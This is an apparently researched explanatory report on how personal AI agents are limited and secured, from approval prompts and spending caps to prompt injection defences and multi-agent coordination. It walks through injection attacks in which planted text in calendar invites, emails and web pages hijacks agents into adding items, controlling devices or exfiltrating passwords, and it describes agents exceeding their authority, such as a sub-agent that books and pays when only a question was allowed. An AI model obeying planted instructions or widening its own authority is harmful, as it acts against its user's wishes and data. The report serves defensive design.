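The usual objection to asking users to approve every action is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts begin to approve them without reading. Meta's executives told reporters that constant requests can lead to reflexive approval and undermine safety, according to Axios. This is why Muse lets previously authorized, lower-risk tasks proceed without a prompt.

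There is little direct evidence from personal agents. Wang and colleagues point to older research on automation, in which people assigned to check a system's recommendations came to accept them with little scrutiny. The better the system performed, the less prepared they were to take over. Summer Yue's overconfidence after weeks without trouble fits this pattern. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of excessive actions. But sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the experiment didn't test how people would respond to their hundredth prompt in a month.

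The number of prompts depends heavily on how the user writes the rules. Suppose Ana's agent proposes the same 18 actions as Yan's. Three spend money, five send or publish something, three delete something, two read private data, and five do none of these.

| Ana's rules | Prompts a day | Excessive actions that run without a prompt | Necessary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18 | 0 | 0 |
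| Ask in all four categories | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about spending and deleting, allow sending, never read private data | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Narrower rules (described below) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Never in all four categories | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Allow everything | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Under the narrower rules, the agent must ask before any payment. It may message people Ana has named in her requests but must ask before messaging anyone else, and it may move things to the trash but must ask before deleting them permanently. It may never read private data. These rules produce as few prompts as the broader mix in the third row, but they don't let the agent post publicly or phone the airport without asking. Five of the six prompts concern excessive actions, and the sixth, for the airport ride, concerns something Ana wanted.

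With 100 actions a day in the same proportions, Ana would see 100 prompts if the agent asked about everything, 72 if it asked in all four categories, and 33 under the narrower rules, which is still a lot. A prompt only gives her a chance to refuse. If she approved excessive actions as often as Yan's participants did, she would still let through between three and five of the seven, even if the agent asked about each one.

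Narrower rules take more thought to write, and few people will write them before they have used an agent. Yan suggests that the software could propose them. If Ana has approved several messages to her roommate, the agent could offer to stop asking before it messages the roommate but still ask before it messages anyone else. She would still have to check that the proposed rule wasn't broader than she meant. The interface could also show examples of what a rule would cover before she accepts it, which might have helped Robb.

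### What different limits prevent

Besides using approval prompts and rules based on an action's consequences, a user or developer can limit an agent by restricting its credentials, capping its spending, having it write drafts, or making its actions easy to reverse.

| Limit | What it can stop | What gets past it | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | An action the user recognizes as wrong | Actions the user approves carelessly or has already allowed | An interruption each time |
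| Rule by consequence | A whole kind of action, if the rule is "never" | Bad actions of a kind the user allows | Time to set up, and useful actions blocked |
| Narrow or expiring credential | Any call outside its scope or after its end date | Misuse within its scope and time | Reconnecting accounts, and tasks that stall |
| Spending cap | Large or repeated payments | Small bad purchases and harm that costs no money | Some legitimate purchases fail |
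| Drafts | A wrong or indiscreet message, before anyone sees it | Mistakes the user overlooks | Reading and sending each message |
| Undo or a short delay | Changes the user notices in time | Anything another person has seen or acted on | Staying alert, and some waiting |

Neither Yan nor Zhang and colleagues tested caps, drafts or undo, so the case for these controls rests mainly on how they work rather than on measured results. The controls are also weaker if they rely on instructions to the model, because it can lose or ignore them.

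A limit enforced outside the agent holds even when the agent misbehaves. After the *Inc.* columnist's complaint about Muse in September, the developer Manton Reece tested whether his own app could read the messages on his Mac. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes how macOS refused to let the app open the message database without Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another program that had this access, the system asked him to confirm. His test shows that an app can't get around this limit by persistence alone, but it doesn't establish what Muse did on the columnist's computer.

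#### Rules by consequence

A rule such as "never delete" depends on software identifying which tools delete things. Yan built a program that uses a model to sort tools by their names, descriptions and inputs. In a test that included many ambiguous tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interventions to 7%. For some difficult tools, the model gave different answers when Yan ran it again.

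The program also judged each tool as a whole, not what the agent was doing with it at the time. A tool that runs commands on a computer can list a folder or erase it, and a single label can't distinguish the two. Yan concludes that such sorting shouldn't be the only barrier. (The participants in the experiment never met these errors, because Yan had assigned the categories by hand.)

#### Narrow and expiring credentials

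Axios reported that Muse lets users limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. An expiring permission is useful when a task has a clear end. If Ana lets an agent use her airline account until Sunday, the agent loses access then, even if she forgets to disconnect it. A limit by service or time wouldn't have helped Robb, though, because Muse sent the messages through the right service, about the right keyboard, within a day.

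Developers can make credentials much narrower than most services do today. Zhou and Zhang describe designs that issue a token for a single session, or tie the user's approval to one exact operation. In the second design, a separate program holds the real credentials and carries out the operation only if it matches what the user approved. If Ana approves a $50 deposit to the restaurant, the agent can't use that approval to pay $80 or to pay someone else. Ana would have to approve each change, which could become tiresome when plans keep shifting.

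Hiding card details from the model, as Meta says Muse does, is a weaker protection because the model can still buy the wrong thing, just as a person can with a card saved in a shop's checkout.

#### Spending caps

A spending cap limits how much a mistake can cost, even if the software can't detect the mistake. If Ana sets a limit of $60 for the dinner errand, the agent can pay the $50 deposit once but not twice. The cap has to apply to total spending on the errand, because a limit of $60 per payment would allow both deposits. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey keep such running totals for a whole session.

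The right amount for a spending cap is hard to choose. A cap high enough for a hotel booking also allows several lounge passes, and one low enough to block a lounge pass also blocks most of what people want a travel agent to buy. In Yan's simulated day, a daily cap of $40 would have allowed the $35 ride and then blocked the insurance and the lounge pass. But if the agent had bought the insurance first, it could not have paid for the ride. A cap would not have stopped the other five excessive actions, which cost no money.

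#### Drafts and undo

Arntz advises people who only want help with writing replies to leave automatic sending off. That would probably have been enough for Robb, because he would have seen his address in the draft, or at least the plan for a visit, before the buyer did. But he would also have lost much of the benefit, since he wanted Muse to spare him the bargaining.

Restricting an agent to drafts needs proper enforcement too, because Gmail's drafting permission also covers sending. The harness has to withhold the send operation. A draft also shows the user more than many approval prompts do. The prompt "Send a reply to the buyer?" leaves out the address contained in the reply, but a user who reads the full draft will see it.

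For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterward. Either would work for archived emails and calendar changes, and Ana wouldn't have to approve each one. But an undo button helps only if she notices the action in time. If the agent moves a promotional email to the trash and the trash empties after 30 days, she has a month. If it messages Ben, she may have only ten seconds to cancel, and she may be in a meeting. Wang and colleagues found that what people can stop or undo depends more on arrangements like these than on the model. The same model can therefore be much safer in one product than in another.

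The most dependable way to stop the agent from telling Ben about the clinic is to keep that information out of its reach. Google Calendar's busy-only permission would hide event details but still let the agent rule out Friday. The agent couldn't move the dinner in Ana's calendar, though, so she would have to do that herself.

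## Hidden instructions in emails, messages and web pages

An agent can also exceed what its user allowed by following a stranger's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker puts such instructions into content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. If the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it.

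The attack is possible because Ana's request, the developer's standing instructions and a stranger's email all end up in the same context window. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", in a passage quoted in *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025). Harnesses label the parts, for example by marking an email as the result of a tool call, and developers train models to distrust orders that appear in such results. But the labels are also text in that sequence, and a model trained to take them into account can still fail to do so.

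Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them as if the website's developer had written them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no separate channel for commands.

Anyone who can influence what an agent reads can try to steer it, which usually takes less effort than tricking a person. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that manipulating a colleague takes social engineering, which organizations counter with training and procedures.

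Attackers can write only some of the content an agent reads. *MetaPI* (2026) turns existing agent tests into injection tests, including one in which an assistant operates nine consumer apps. Much of the content that looked external in those apps came from the service itself or from the user. For example, a bank calculates a user's balance, so an attacker can't put instructions there, but someone who sends the user a dollar may be able to write them in the payment memo.

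### From a calendar invitation to a shopping list

Suppose a stranger invites Ana to a webinar, and the invitation appears on her calendar before she has accepted it. In the description, the stranger has included an instruction for AI assistants to add twelve lemons to the shopping list.

| Step | What happens | Whose wishes it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks what she has on today | Ana's |
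| 2 | The agent fetches the day's events, and their descriptions enter the context | Ana's |
| 3 | The model produces a call that adds lemons to her shopping list | The stranger's |
| 4 | The harness runs the call, because Ana has connected the shopping app | The stranger's |
| 5 | The agent tells Ana about her appointments | Ana's |

Ana gets a correct answer and may not notice the lemons until she is in the shop. Neither app malfunctioned. The calendar returned the event as the stranger wrote it, and the shopping app accepted a valid call from an authorized agent.

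In August 2025, a team of Israeli researchers demonstrated such an attack on Google's assistant, Gemini. After a user asked about upcoming events, instructions in a calendar invitation could make Gemini operate lights and other devices in the user's home. The team had told Google about the problem in February, and Google added defenses, including filters and more requests for confirmation.

Planted text can mislead an agent without giving it a new task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks that redirect an agent from attacks that feed it false information while it does what the user asked. If someone sends a fake email saying the restaurant has moved, Ana's agent may put the wrong address in her calendar. Training the agent to ignore strangers' commands won't necessarily prevent this, because it was following only Ana's instructions.

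### When linked apps become dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features of an AI agent that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft.

| What the agent lacks | Example | Why the theft fails |
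|---|---|---|
| Private data | It browses the web and posts comments, but can't open Ana's accounts | It has nothing of hers to reveal |
| Strangers' content | It reads only notes that Ana wrote and emails them to her | The attacker has nowhere to plant instructions |
| A way out | It summarizes her inbox but can't send or browse | The data stays with Ana |

A user who connects apps one at a time can give an agent all three abilities without noticing: reading private data, reading content from strangers, and sending information out. Ana might give her agent her tax documents in March, when it has no internet access, and let it browse the web in June, and neither decision would look reckless. An email account with permission to send provides all three from the start, since it holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can reply.

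The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated the full combination in 2025 on Antigravity, Google's tool for programmers. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a web page that posed as a technical guide and contained instructions in letters one pixel high. The instructions led Gemini to collect passwords and code from the user's files. Gemini then started a second agent, called a sub-agent, to send the data out by opening the attacker's website in a browser.

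As that case shows, an agent can leak data without sending a message, because it can put information into the web address it opens. OpenAI added a check for this, called Safe Url, to ChatGPT. According to Blockchain News, when the check detects that a request would pass on details from the conversation, ChatGPT shows the user those details and sends the request only if the user confirms.

Willison's combination covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete files or buy something requires only a tool that can carry it out, without access to private data or a channel back to the attacker.

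### One attempt and many attempts

A model that resists 99% of attacks is still vulnerable to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the attacker's pass@100, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts, is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

However, real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a late-2025 model at three different numbers of attempts.

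| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because, as with ordinary tasks, some situations are much easier than others. Once the attacker has succeeded in the easy ones, further attempts add few successes. The one-attempt rate still understates the risk. It was 4.7% for a model that a persistent attacker defeated in most cases.

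An attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, as Anthropic notes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one of those thousand agents would obey the hidden instructions on average. But a success rate averaged over many different attacks does little to predict how well any one email will work, and that email might succeed against hundreds of the agents or none.

### Test results from 2026

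Many of the attacks in current tests come from people competing to break agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model failed at least some of the time.

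The security company Gray Swan, which organized the competition, turned such attacks into a benchmark with 37 scenarios. It kept 1,804 attacks that worked on many models. Anthropic published these results in September 2026 for models that the competitions had not targeted.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
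| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most others. With the same number of attempts against Fable 5.1, they succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a screen and in none when it used tool calls, which suggests that a connector may be safer than a browser for the same task.

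Such scores go out of date as attackers learn. When Opus 5 came out, its rate at 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, the rate was 4.8% on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the model behind Dots at launch, resisted 99.79% of attacks that planted instructions in outside content, up from 96.23%. About one attack in 480 succeeded, compared with one in 27 before. OpenAI also stopped using an older injection test for connectors because recent models had nearly perfect scores on it. These percentages come from OpenAI's own test environments and don't give the chance that an attack on a real user will work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same caution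 about the previous model's results.

Attackers do better when they can adapt to their target. Anthropic let an automated attacker from Gray Swan practice on 40 coding scenarios and then make 200 attempts at each against Fable 5.1. When a safety filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The attacker succeeded in 57% of its attempts and broke 38 of the 40 scenarios, but every success was against Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1. Few real attackers could practice on their exact target like this, but the result shows that a product can be much easier to attack than its main model if it sometimes uses another one, as Dots has done since November.

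### Training and filters

OpenAI trains its models to carry on with the user's task while resisting injections written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Such training is probably the main reason attack success rates have fallen so much. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, an attacker trying to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a screen succeeded on the first attempt in 17.8% of cases and within 200 attempts in 78.6%. In a similar test in September, which also allowed 200 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 scenarios.

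A more capable model isn't always harder to fool. With safeguards off, attacks in a browser succeeded in 0.28% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.09% against the larger Opus 5. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attack unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI's main injection test also uses GPT-Red, so Astra may do better on it than it would against a new attacker.

Filters add a second barrier outside the main model. Anthropic has two, and an attack has to get past both. One inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and the other can block dangerous tool calls before they run. Meta's Sentinel, which has to approve whatever Muse does on the internet, also works at this second stage.

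How much filters help depends on the setting. In the coding test, the filter on incoming content cut the adaptive attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. When Opus 5 operated a screen without extended reasoning, the same filter lowered the rate only from 3.6% to 3.3%.

The two filters together did best in a browser. Anthropic tested 110 web environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, across ten of the environments. With both filters on, none did. However, the attacks had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or its filters. The sample is also too small to rule out attacks succeeding in two or three of every hundred environments.

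Filters inconvenience the user when they block harmless messages. A restaurant may email Ana asking her to reply "yes" to keep her table, and her landlord may email asking for a photo of the electricity meter. Both emails contain instructions from someone else, but she would want her agent to help with both.

### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the agent so that no model both reads strangers' text and decides what to do. This approach doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the parts of the design.

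| Part | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Only the user's request | Writes the plan |
| Reading model | Emails, web pages and other outside content | Extracts information, but can't use tools |
| Interpreter (ordinary software) | The plan and the extracted values | Tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against rules |

For Ana's dinner, the planning model would list the steps before any model opened Ben's message: get the evenings he suggests, compare them with her calendar, find a table, change the booking, and message Ben. The reading model would then open the chat and return the evenings. If someone had planted an instruction there to forward Ana's email, the reading model could not carry it out, and the plan would have no step for forwarding email.

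An attacker could still try to change a value that the plan uses, such as the address for a message. The interpreter is meant to block this. For example, a rule could require the recipient to come from Ana's request or her contacts, and the interpreter would then reject an address from a web page. It can't check whether a permitted value is true, so a false closing time for the restaurant would get through.

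CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo test. *PI-Hunter* (2026) explains that this test plants instructions in the content of simulated apps for banking, workplace chat, travel, email, calendars and files. However, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL's guarantees, compared with 84% without any defense. Someone also has to write the rules CaMeL enforces, and strict rules will block some legitimate actions or send them to the user for approval.

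Computer use is harder to plan in advance because the agent doesn't know what the screen will show. In 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted the idea by having the planner include branches, such as what to do if a login page appears. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of desktop tasks. An attacker could change how a page looked to push the agent into the wrong branch, making it take a step that the plan allowed, but at the wrong time.

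A simpler measure is to withhold tools that a task doesn't need. An agent can summarize Ana's inbox just as well without permission to send, delete or browse, and a planted instruction to forward her messages would then fail even if the model tried to follow it. But if Ana next asks the agent to answer one of the emails, the harness has to give it permission to send, and the planted instruction may already be in the context. Starting a new session for the reply, with only the email she wants to answer, would keep the other emails out.

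### Whether design can contain the problem

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Attackers' success rates have since fallen sharply, and The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 raised the possibility that Anthropic had solved the problem for browsers. The article's evidence was that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In the September test, Opus 5 also had no failures with both filters on, but attackers broke 7 of 110 environments with the filters off. The zero rate therefore applies to the product with its safeguards, and a developer who builds on the model without them doesn't get the same protection.

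People who think design can contain the problem assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what it can do when that happens. Databases became safe from malicious text this way, without having to recognize it. This approach suits much of what people want from an agent, because the user's request already determines the steps. For example, moving a dinner never requires forwarding Ana's email, whatever a stranger writes in the chat with Ben.

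Some requests require the agent to do what a message asks. If Ana says "take care of the form from school", only the school's email explains which form it is, what to attach and where to send it. The planner can't write those steps without reading the email, but reading it exposes the planner to injection again. Unsubscribing from email lists, an everyday task in OpenAI's LifeVal evaluation, poses a similar problem because the agent has to follow directions that a stranger put in each email.

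No design can guarantee that outsiders won't influence the agent during these errands, but a design can limit the damage. The agent could unsubscribe Ana from her newsletters in a separate session that contains only their links and has no access to the rest of her mail. A malicious newsletter might still send the agent to the wrong page, but the agent could reveal little except her email address. The school form is harder to isolate because it may ask for her child's date of birth and a doctor's name, which the agent has to send to someone.

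## Using several agents together at work and at home

Handling Ana's newsletters in a separate session from the rest of her mail in effect gives her a second agent. People also run several agents to finish work faster or to keep parts of their lives apart. Using several agents creates new ways to fail, because each one has only part of the information.

### Four common arrangements

In one arrangement, a main agent hands work to others. Voorhees found his single conversation with his dot getting crowded. When an idea grew into a full project, he moved it to a separate thread in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and had the dot manage it. He had done this only a couple of times.

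Other users give each agent its own area. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) shows a user with a list of bots. One has cut the inbox to three messages, another has collected 14 receipts but is still missing one for an Uber ride, and a third has found three apartments. This is the company's mock-up, so it illustrates the designers' intent but doesn't show how well such a team works. Voorhees would also like separate dots for work and personal tasks.

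Several people can also share an agent, or let their own agents share records. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), published under the company's newer name, describes a bot that a team uses together. Members share the bot's files and skills, but the bot keeps separate memories and private conversations for each person. A family might instead give each adult an agent and let the agents all edit one calendar and one shopping list. There is much less evidence about families than about workplaces.

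An agent may also deal with an agent that belongs to someone else. Muse agreed on a price for Matt Robb's keyboard with a human buyer, but the buyer could have used an agent too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organization controls every agent, several organizations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no shared authority. The report doesn't analyze dealings between two consumers' agents, but the distinction is useful at home too. Ana can change the settings of all her own agents, but she needs her partner Leo's agreement to change his agent's settings, and she has no say over a restaurant's agent.

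### Who runs several agents, and for what

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of usage data, which covers Codex. More than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. But among individual customers who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of customers with business accounts. If the 10% also holds for individual customers, fewer than one in a thousand of them ran three or more agents at once.

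OpenAI's own staff use agents far more. According to OpenAI, by June 2026 the heaviest 1% of daily users on its staff regularly ran agents in parallel for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. But OpenAI's employees know the models unusually well and have no usage limits, and Johnston and colleagues warn that they don't represent a typical organization. The Next Web adds that every figure in the study comes from a company that profits from the product.

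Most Codex users are developers. About 20% are office workers, who mainly delegate reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts, according to OpenAI. People use browser agents for a wider range of tasks. A 2025 study of Perplexity's agent, cited by Johnston and colleagues, found people using it for shopping, travel, learning, media and job searches as well as work. None of these figures measures how often people combine several agents for household errands.

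Running several agents also demands more attention. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that some heavy users said supervising several fast-moving agents left them mentally "fried". If Ana has three agents and each sends her six approval prompts a day, she has 18 to read, and each may concern an errand she has half forgotten.

### How the agents coordinate

Agents coordinate in four main ways, and each leaves something out.

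| Method | Example | What the receiving agent may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated instruction | Ana's main agent tells a sub-agent to find a table | Anything the instruction omits |
| Shared file or record | Ana's and Leo's agents read the family calendar | What the other agent is about to do |
| Schedule or trigger | An agent starts whenever the calendar changes | Why the calendar changed |
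| Message | Leo's agent asks Ana's to book a restaurant | Whether Ana's agent has accepted the job |

A sub-agent usually starts with a fresh context window, so it sees the main agent's instruction but not the conversation that led to it. It does its part and returns a short report. This saves room in the main agent's context, but the instruction has to contain everything the sub-agent needs to know.

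Agents can message each other in the same places people do. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) illustrates this with a workplace chat in which one bot asks for changes to some advertisements and another writes the first draft. Colleagues can read the exchange and step in, which they can't easily do when agents communicate only through a private file.

### Details lost in a handover

Suppose Ana writes, "Find somewhere for dinner with Ben on Saturday. He's allergic to nuts, and nothing too late." Her main agent tells a sub-agent to find a table for two on Saturday evening but doesn't mention the allergy. The sub-agent finds one at 9:30 in a Thai restaurant and notes that the kitchen can't guarantee nut-free dishes, but it reports only the restaurant's name and the time. The main agent therefore has no reason to doubt the result.

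*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on groups of agents, describes a classification of four ways a handover can fail: data gaps (missing information), referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. In Ana's case, referential drift might mean that "the dinner" comes to refer to a different dinner, and signal corruption might mean that 7:30 becomes 9:30. A capability gap might mean that the sub-agent can't book a table.

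*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates how many findings are lost when a main agent delegates work to sub-agents. The estimate combines two figures from different sets of recorded sessions. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next output mentioned it 57% of the time. When one agent gave another an instruction, the work went off target about one time in 16. Multiplying 0.57 by the 94% of instructions that stayed on target gives 0.54, so a main agent with one layer of sub-agents would keep an estimated 54% of the findings it would have kept by working alone. With two layers, it would keep 29%.

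These loss figures are probably too high for ordinary errands. An agent may leave out a search result because it is useless, which isn't a loss. The figure for instructions also counts all the work that follows a misunderstood instruction as worthless, though some of it may be usable.

Sub-agents partly make up for the losses by keeping many errors out of the main agent's context. If a task produces 400 findings, an agent working alone takes all of them into its context, including any that are wrong. With 20 sub-agents that handle 20 findings each, the main agent reads only 20 reports, and the harness later discards the sub-agents' contexts, along with many of the errors. By one calculation, one layer of sub-agents overtakes a single agent of the same cost at about 400 findings, far more than the perhaps ten needed to reschedule a dinner.

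Agents in He's data delegated to sub-agents in 7.8% of sessions, typically at the start. They were no more likely to delegate as their context filled up, although saving context is the usual reason for using sub-agents.

The main agent can reduce the losses by passing on Ana's exact words along with its own instruction. The sub-agent can return a link to the booking page so that the main agent can check the details itself. Both steps add text to the context, so delegation saves less space.

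### Two agents, no dinner

When agents divide work by area, tasks that span two areas can be left undone. Suppose Ana has one agent for email and another for her calendar, and the school emails her that a form is due on Friday. The email agent adds the deadline to the calendar and treats the matter as settled. The calendar agent shows Ana a reminder on Friday morning but doesn't fill in the form, because that is the email agent's job. The form hasn't been sent, even though both agents followed their instructions.

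To prevent this, every task needs one named owner, and the agent handing over a task, here the email agent, should remain responsible until the receiving agent accepts it. An agent that can't take the task has to refuse it explicitly, and a scheduled check can alert Ana to any task without an owner. She may also have to decide in advance which agent gets tasks that span two areas, since both could refuse them.

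### Two agents, two dinners

Suppose Ana and Leo each tell their own agent to make sure the family has somewhere to eat on Saturday, when Ana's mother visits. Both agents start at 6 p.m. and check the shared calendar before booking.

| Time | Ana's agent | Leo's agent | Dinners in the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00:00 | Sees no dinner | | 0 |
| 6:00:20 | Looks for a table | Sees no dinner | 0 |
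| 6:01:10 | Books an Italian restaurant | Looks for a table | 0 |
| 6:01:30 | Adds the booking | | 1 |
| 6:01:50 | | Books a Thai restaurant | 1 |
| 6:02:10 | | Adds the booking | 2 |

Both agents read the calendar correctly, but Leo's agent acted on what it had read 90 seconds earlier. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on when each agent acts.

If two agents each needed two minutes and started at random times of day, they would overlap only about 0.3% of the time. Agents that start on the same schedule, or in response to the same message from Ana's mother, will overlap nearly every time. Staggering their schedules would prevent most of these clashes, but not those triggered by a message.

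Checking the calendar again just before booking also helps. At 6:01:50, Leo's agent would have seen the Italian restaurant on the calendar and stopped. But if it had been ready to book at 6:01:20, after Ana's agent had booked but before the entry was on the calendar, the second check would have found nothing. The request keys that prevent duplicate payments wouldn't help, because two agents booking different restaurants are making separate requests.

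#### A lock

A lock closes this gap by making each agent claim the task before starting it. Each agent asks a shared database to create a claim called "dinner, Saturday" only if none exists. The database checks for the claim and creates it in one operation, so only one request can succeed. Ana's agent gets the claim at 6:00:00. When Leo's agent asks 20 seconds later, its request fails, and it waits or drops the task. Ana's agent releases the claim once it has booked the restaurant and added the booking to the calendar. Any agent that gets the claim next has to read the calendar again before acting.

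A calendar entry that reads "booking dinner, please wait" can't serve as a lock, because most calendars accept two events at the same hour and both agents could add one. The agents also need to use the same name for the task. If Leo's agent claims "meal with Ana's mother" and the other agent claims the same dinner under a different name, the database will grant both claims.

An agent can also crash while it holds a claim, so claims normally expire, say after ten minutes. But an agent that was only slow may finish its booking after another agent has taken over. Checking immediately before booking that it still holds the claim leaves only a small risk of a double booking.

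#### A single owner

The family can avoid locks by letting only Ana's agent book restaurants. Leo's agent sends its requests to Ana's, which handles requests one at a time and finds its earlier booking when a second request arrives. This is easier to set up than locks, and the family always knows which agent to ask. However, if Ana's agent is offline, no agent can book a table. The rule also works only if Leo's agent can't make bookings, which is hard to guarantee when it has a browser. Neither this rule nor a lock stops Leo from phoning a restaurant himself.

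Shared lists can lose information in a similar way. If two agents both read a shopping list of milk and bread, one might save "milk, bread, eggs" and the other might then save "milk, bread, rice", which deletes the eggs. Adding single items instead of saving the whole list prevents this. A service can also number each version of the list and reject a save based on an old version, so that the second agent has to read the list again.

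### Agents that keep triggering each other

Suppose Ana's agent keeps an hour free before every dinner for travel, and Leo's agent keeps the same hour free for the children's bedtime. Both agents run whenever the calendar changes. Leo's agent moves the dinner to 8:30 to protect bedtime, and Ana's moves it back because the reservation is for 8. If both agents also notify the guests of each change, Ana's mother may get a dozen messages before anyone notices the conflict.

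Testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal problems caused by interactions between them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human oversight of autonomous systems, points out that interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when each controller works as designed. It concludes that checking every component can't replace checking the whole system.

The number of actions depends on how many further actions each one triggers. If each change triggers an average of 0.5 further changes, one change by Ana will lead to about two changes in total, including hers, before the activity dies out. If the average is 0.9, the total is about ten. If it is one or more, the activity can continue until something outside the agents stops it. Connecting a new agent to the calendar can push the average above one even if nobody has changed the existing agents.

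Harnesses can break such loops by labeling every change with the agent that made it and the change that triggered it, then refusing to start an agent after, say, three automatic changes in a row. Having each agent ignore only its own changes isn't enough, because it would still react to the other agent's. A cap on messages per hour limits the damage if the labels get lost, for example when one agent sends an ordinary email and another treats it as a new request. Ana and Leo still have to decide whether the children's bedtime matters more than the booking.

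### Authority that widens along the way

An agent can pass on more authority than the next agent needs. Suppose Ana asks her main agent to find out whether Ben likes Thai food. The main agent tells a sub-agent to "sort out Saturday with Ben" and gives it the same access it has to her chats, calendar and saved card. The sub-agent books a restaurant and pays a deposit. Ana had only allowed a question, but the broader instruction led the sub-agent to make a booking, and the access to her card let it pay.

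Shared accounts can also widen an agent's authority. The bots in Grok Bot share one computer in the cloud, where they can sign in to websites, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). Unless the software separates their logins, a bot that searches for apartments might be able to use an account the user opened for a bot that handles receipts. When a team shares a bot, an administrator can connect an application for everyone. A colleague could then ask the bot for a document they can't open themselves, so the bot would have to check the colleague's permissions as well as its own.

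The safest rule is that authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. The main agent would give the sub-agent a credential that covers only this conversation with Ben and gives no access to the card. If the sub-agent needs more access, the harness should send the approval prompt to Ana, because a main agent that answers for her can approve a request that came from its own misunderstanding. It also helps to record who asked for each action and which agents passed the request on. Otherwise Ana may see only that "an agent" paid a deposit.

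### How groups of agents fail in tests

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, published in 2025 by researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley, was the first systematic classification of these failures. The researchers read 150 trajectories closely, defined 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and had a model label more than 1,600 trajectories from seven systems. The shares below are He's counts, and one trajectory can appear in several rows.

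| Group | Share of trajectories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 58% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions |
| Misalignment between agents | 53% | An agent ignores another's input or withholds information |
| Checking the result | 55% | The agents stop early or approve a wrong result |

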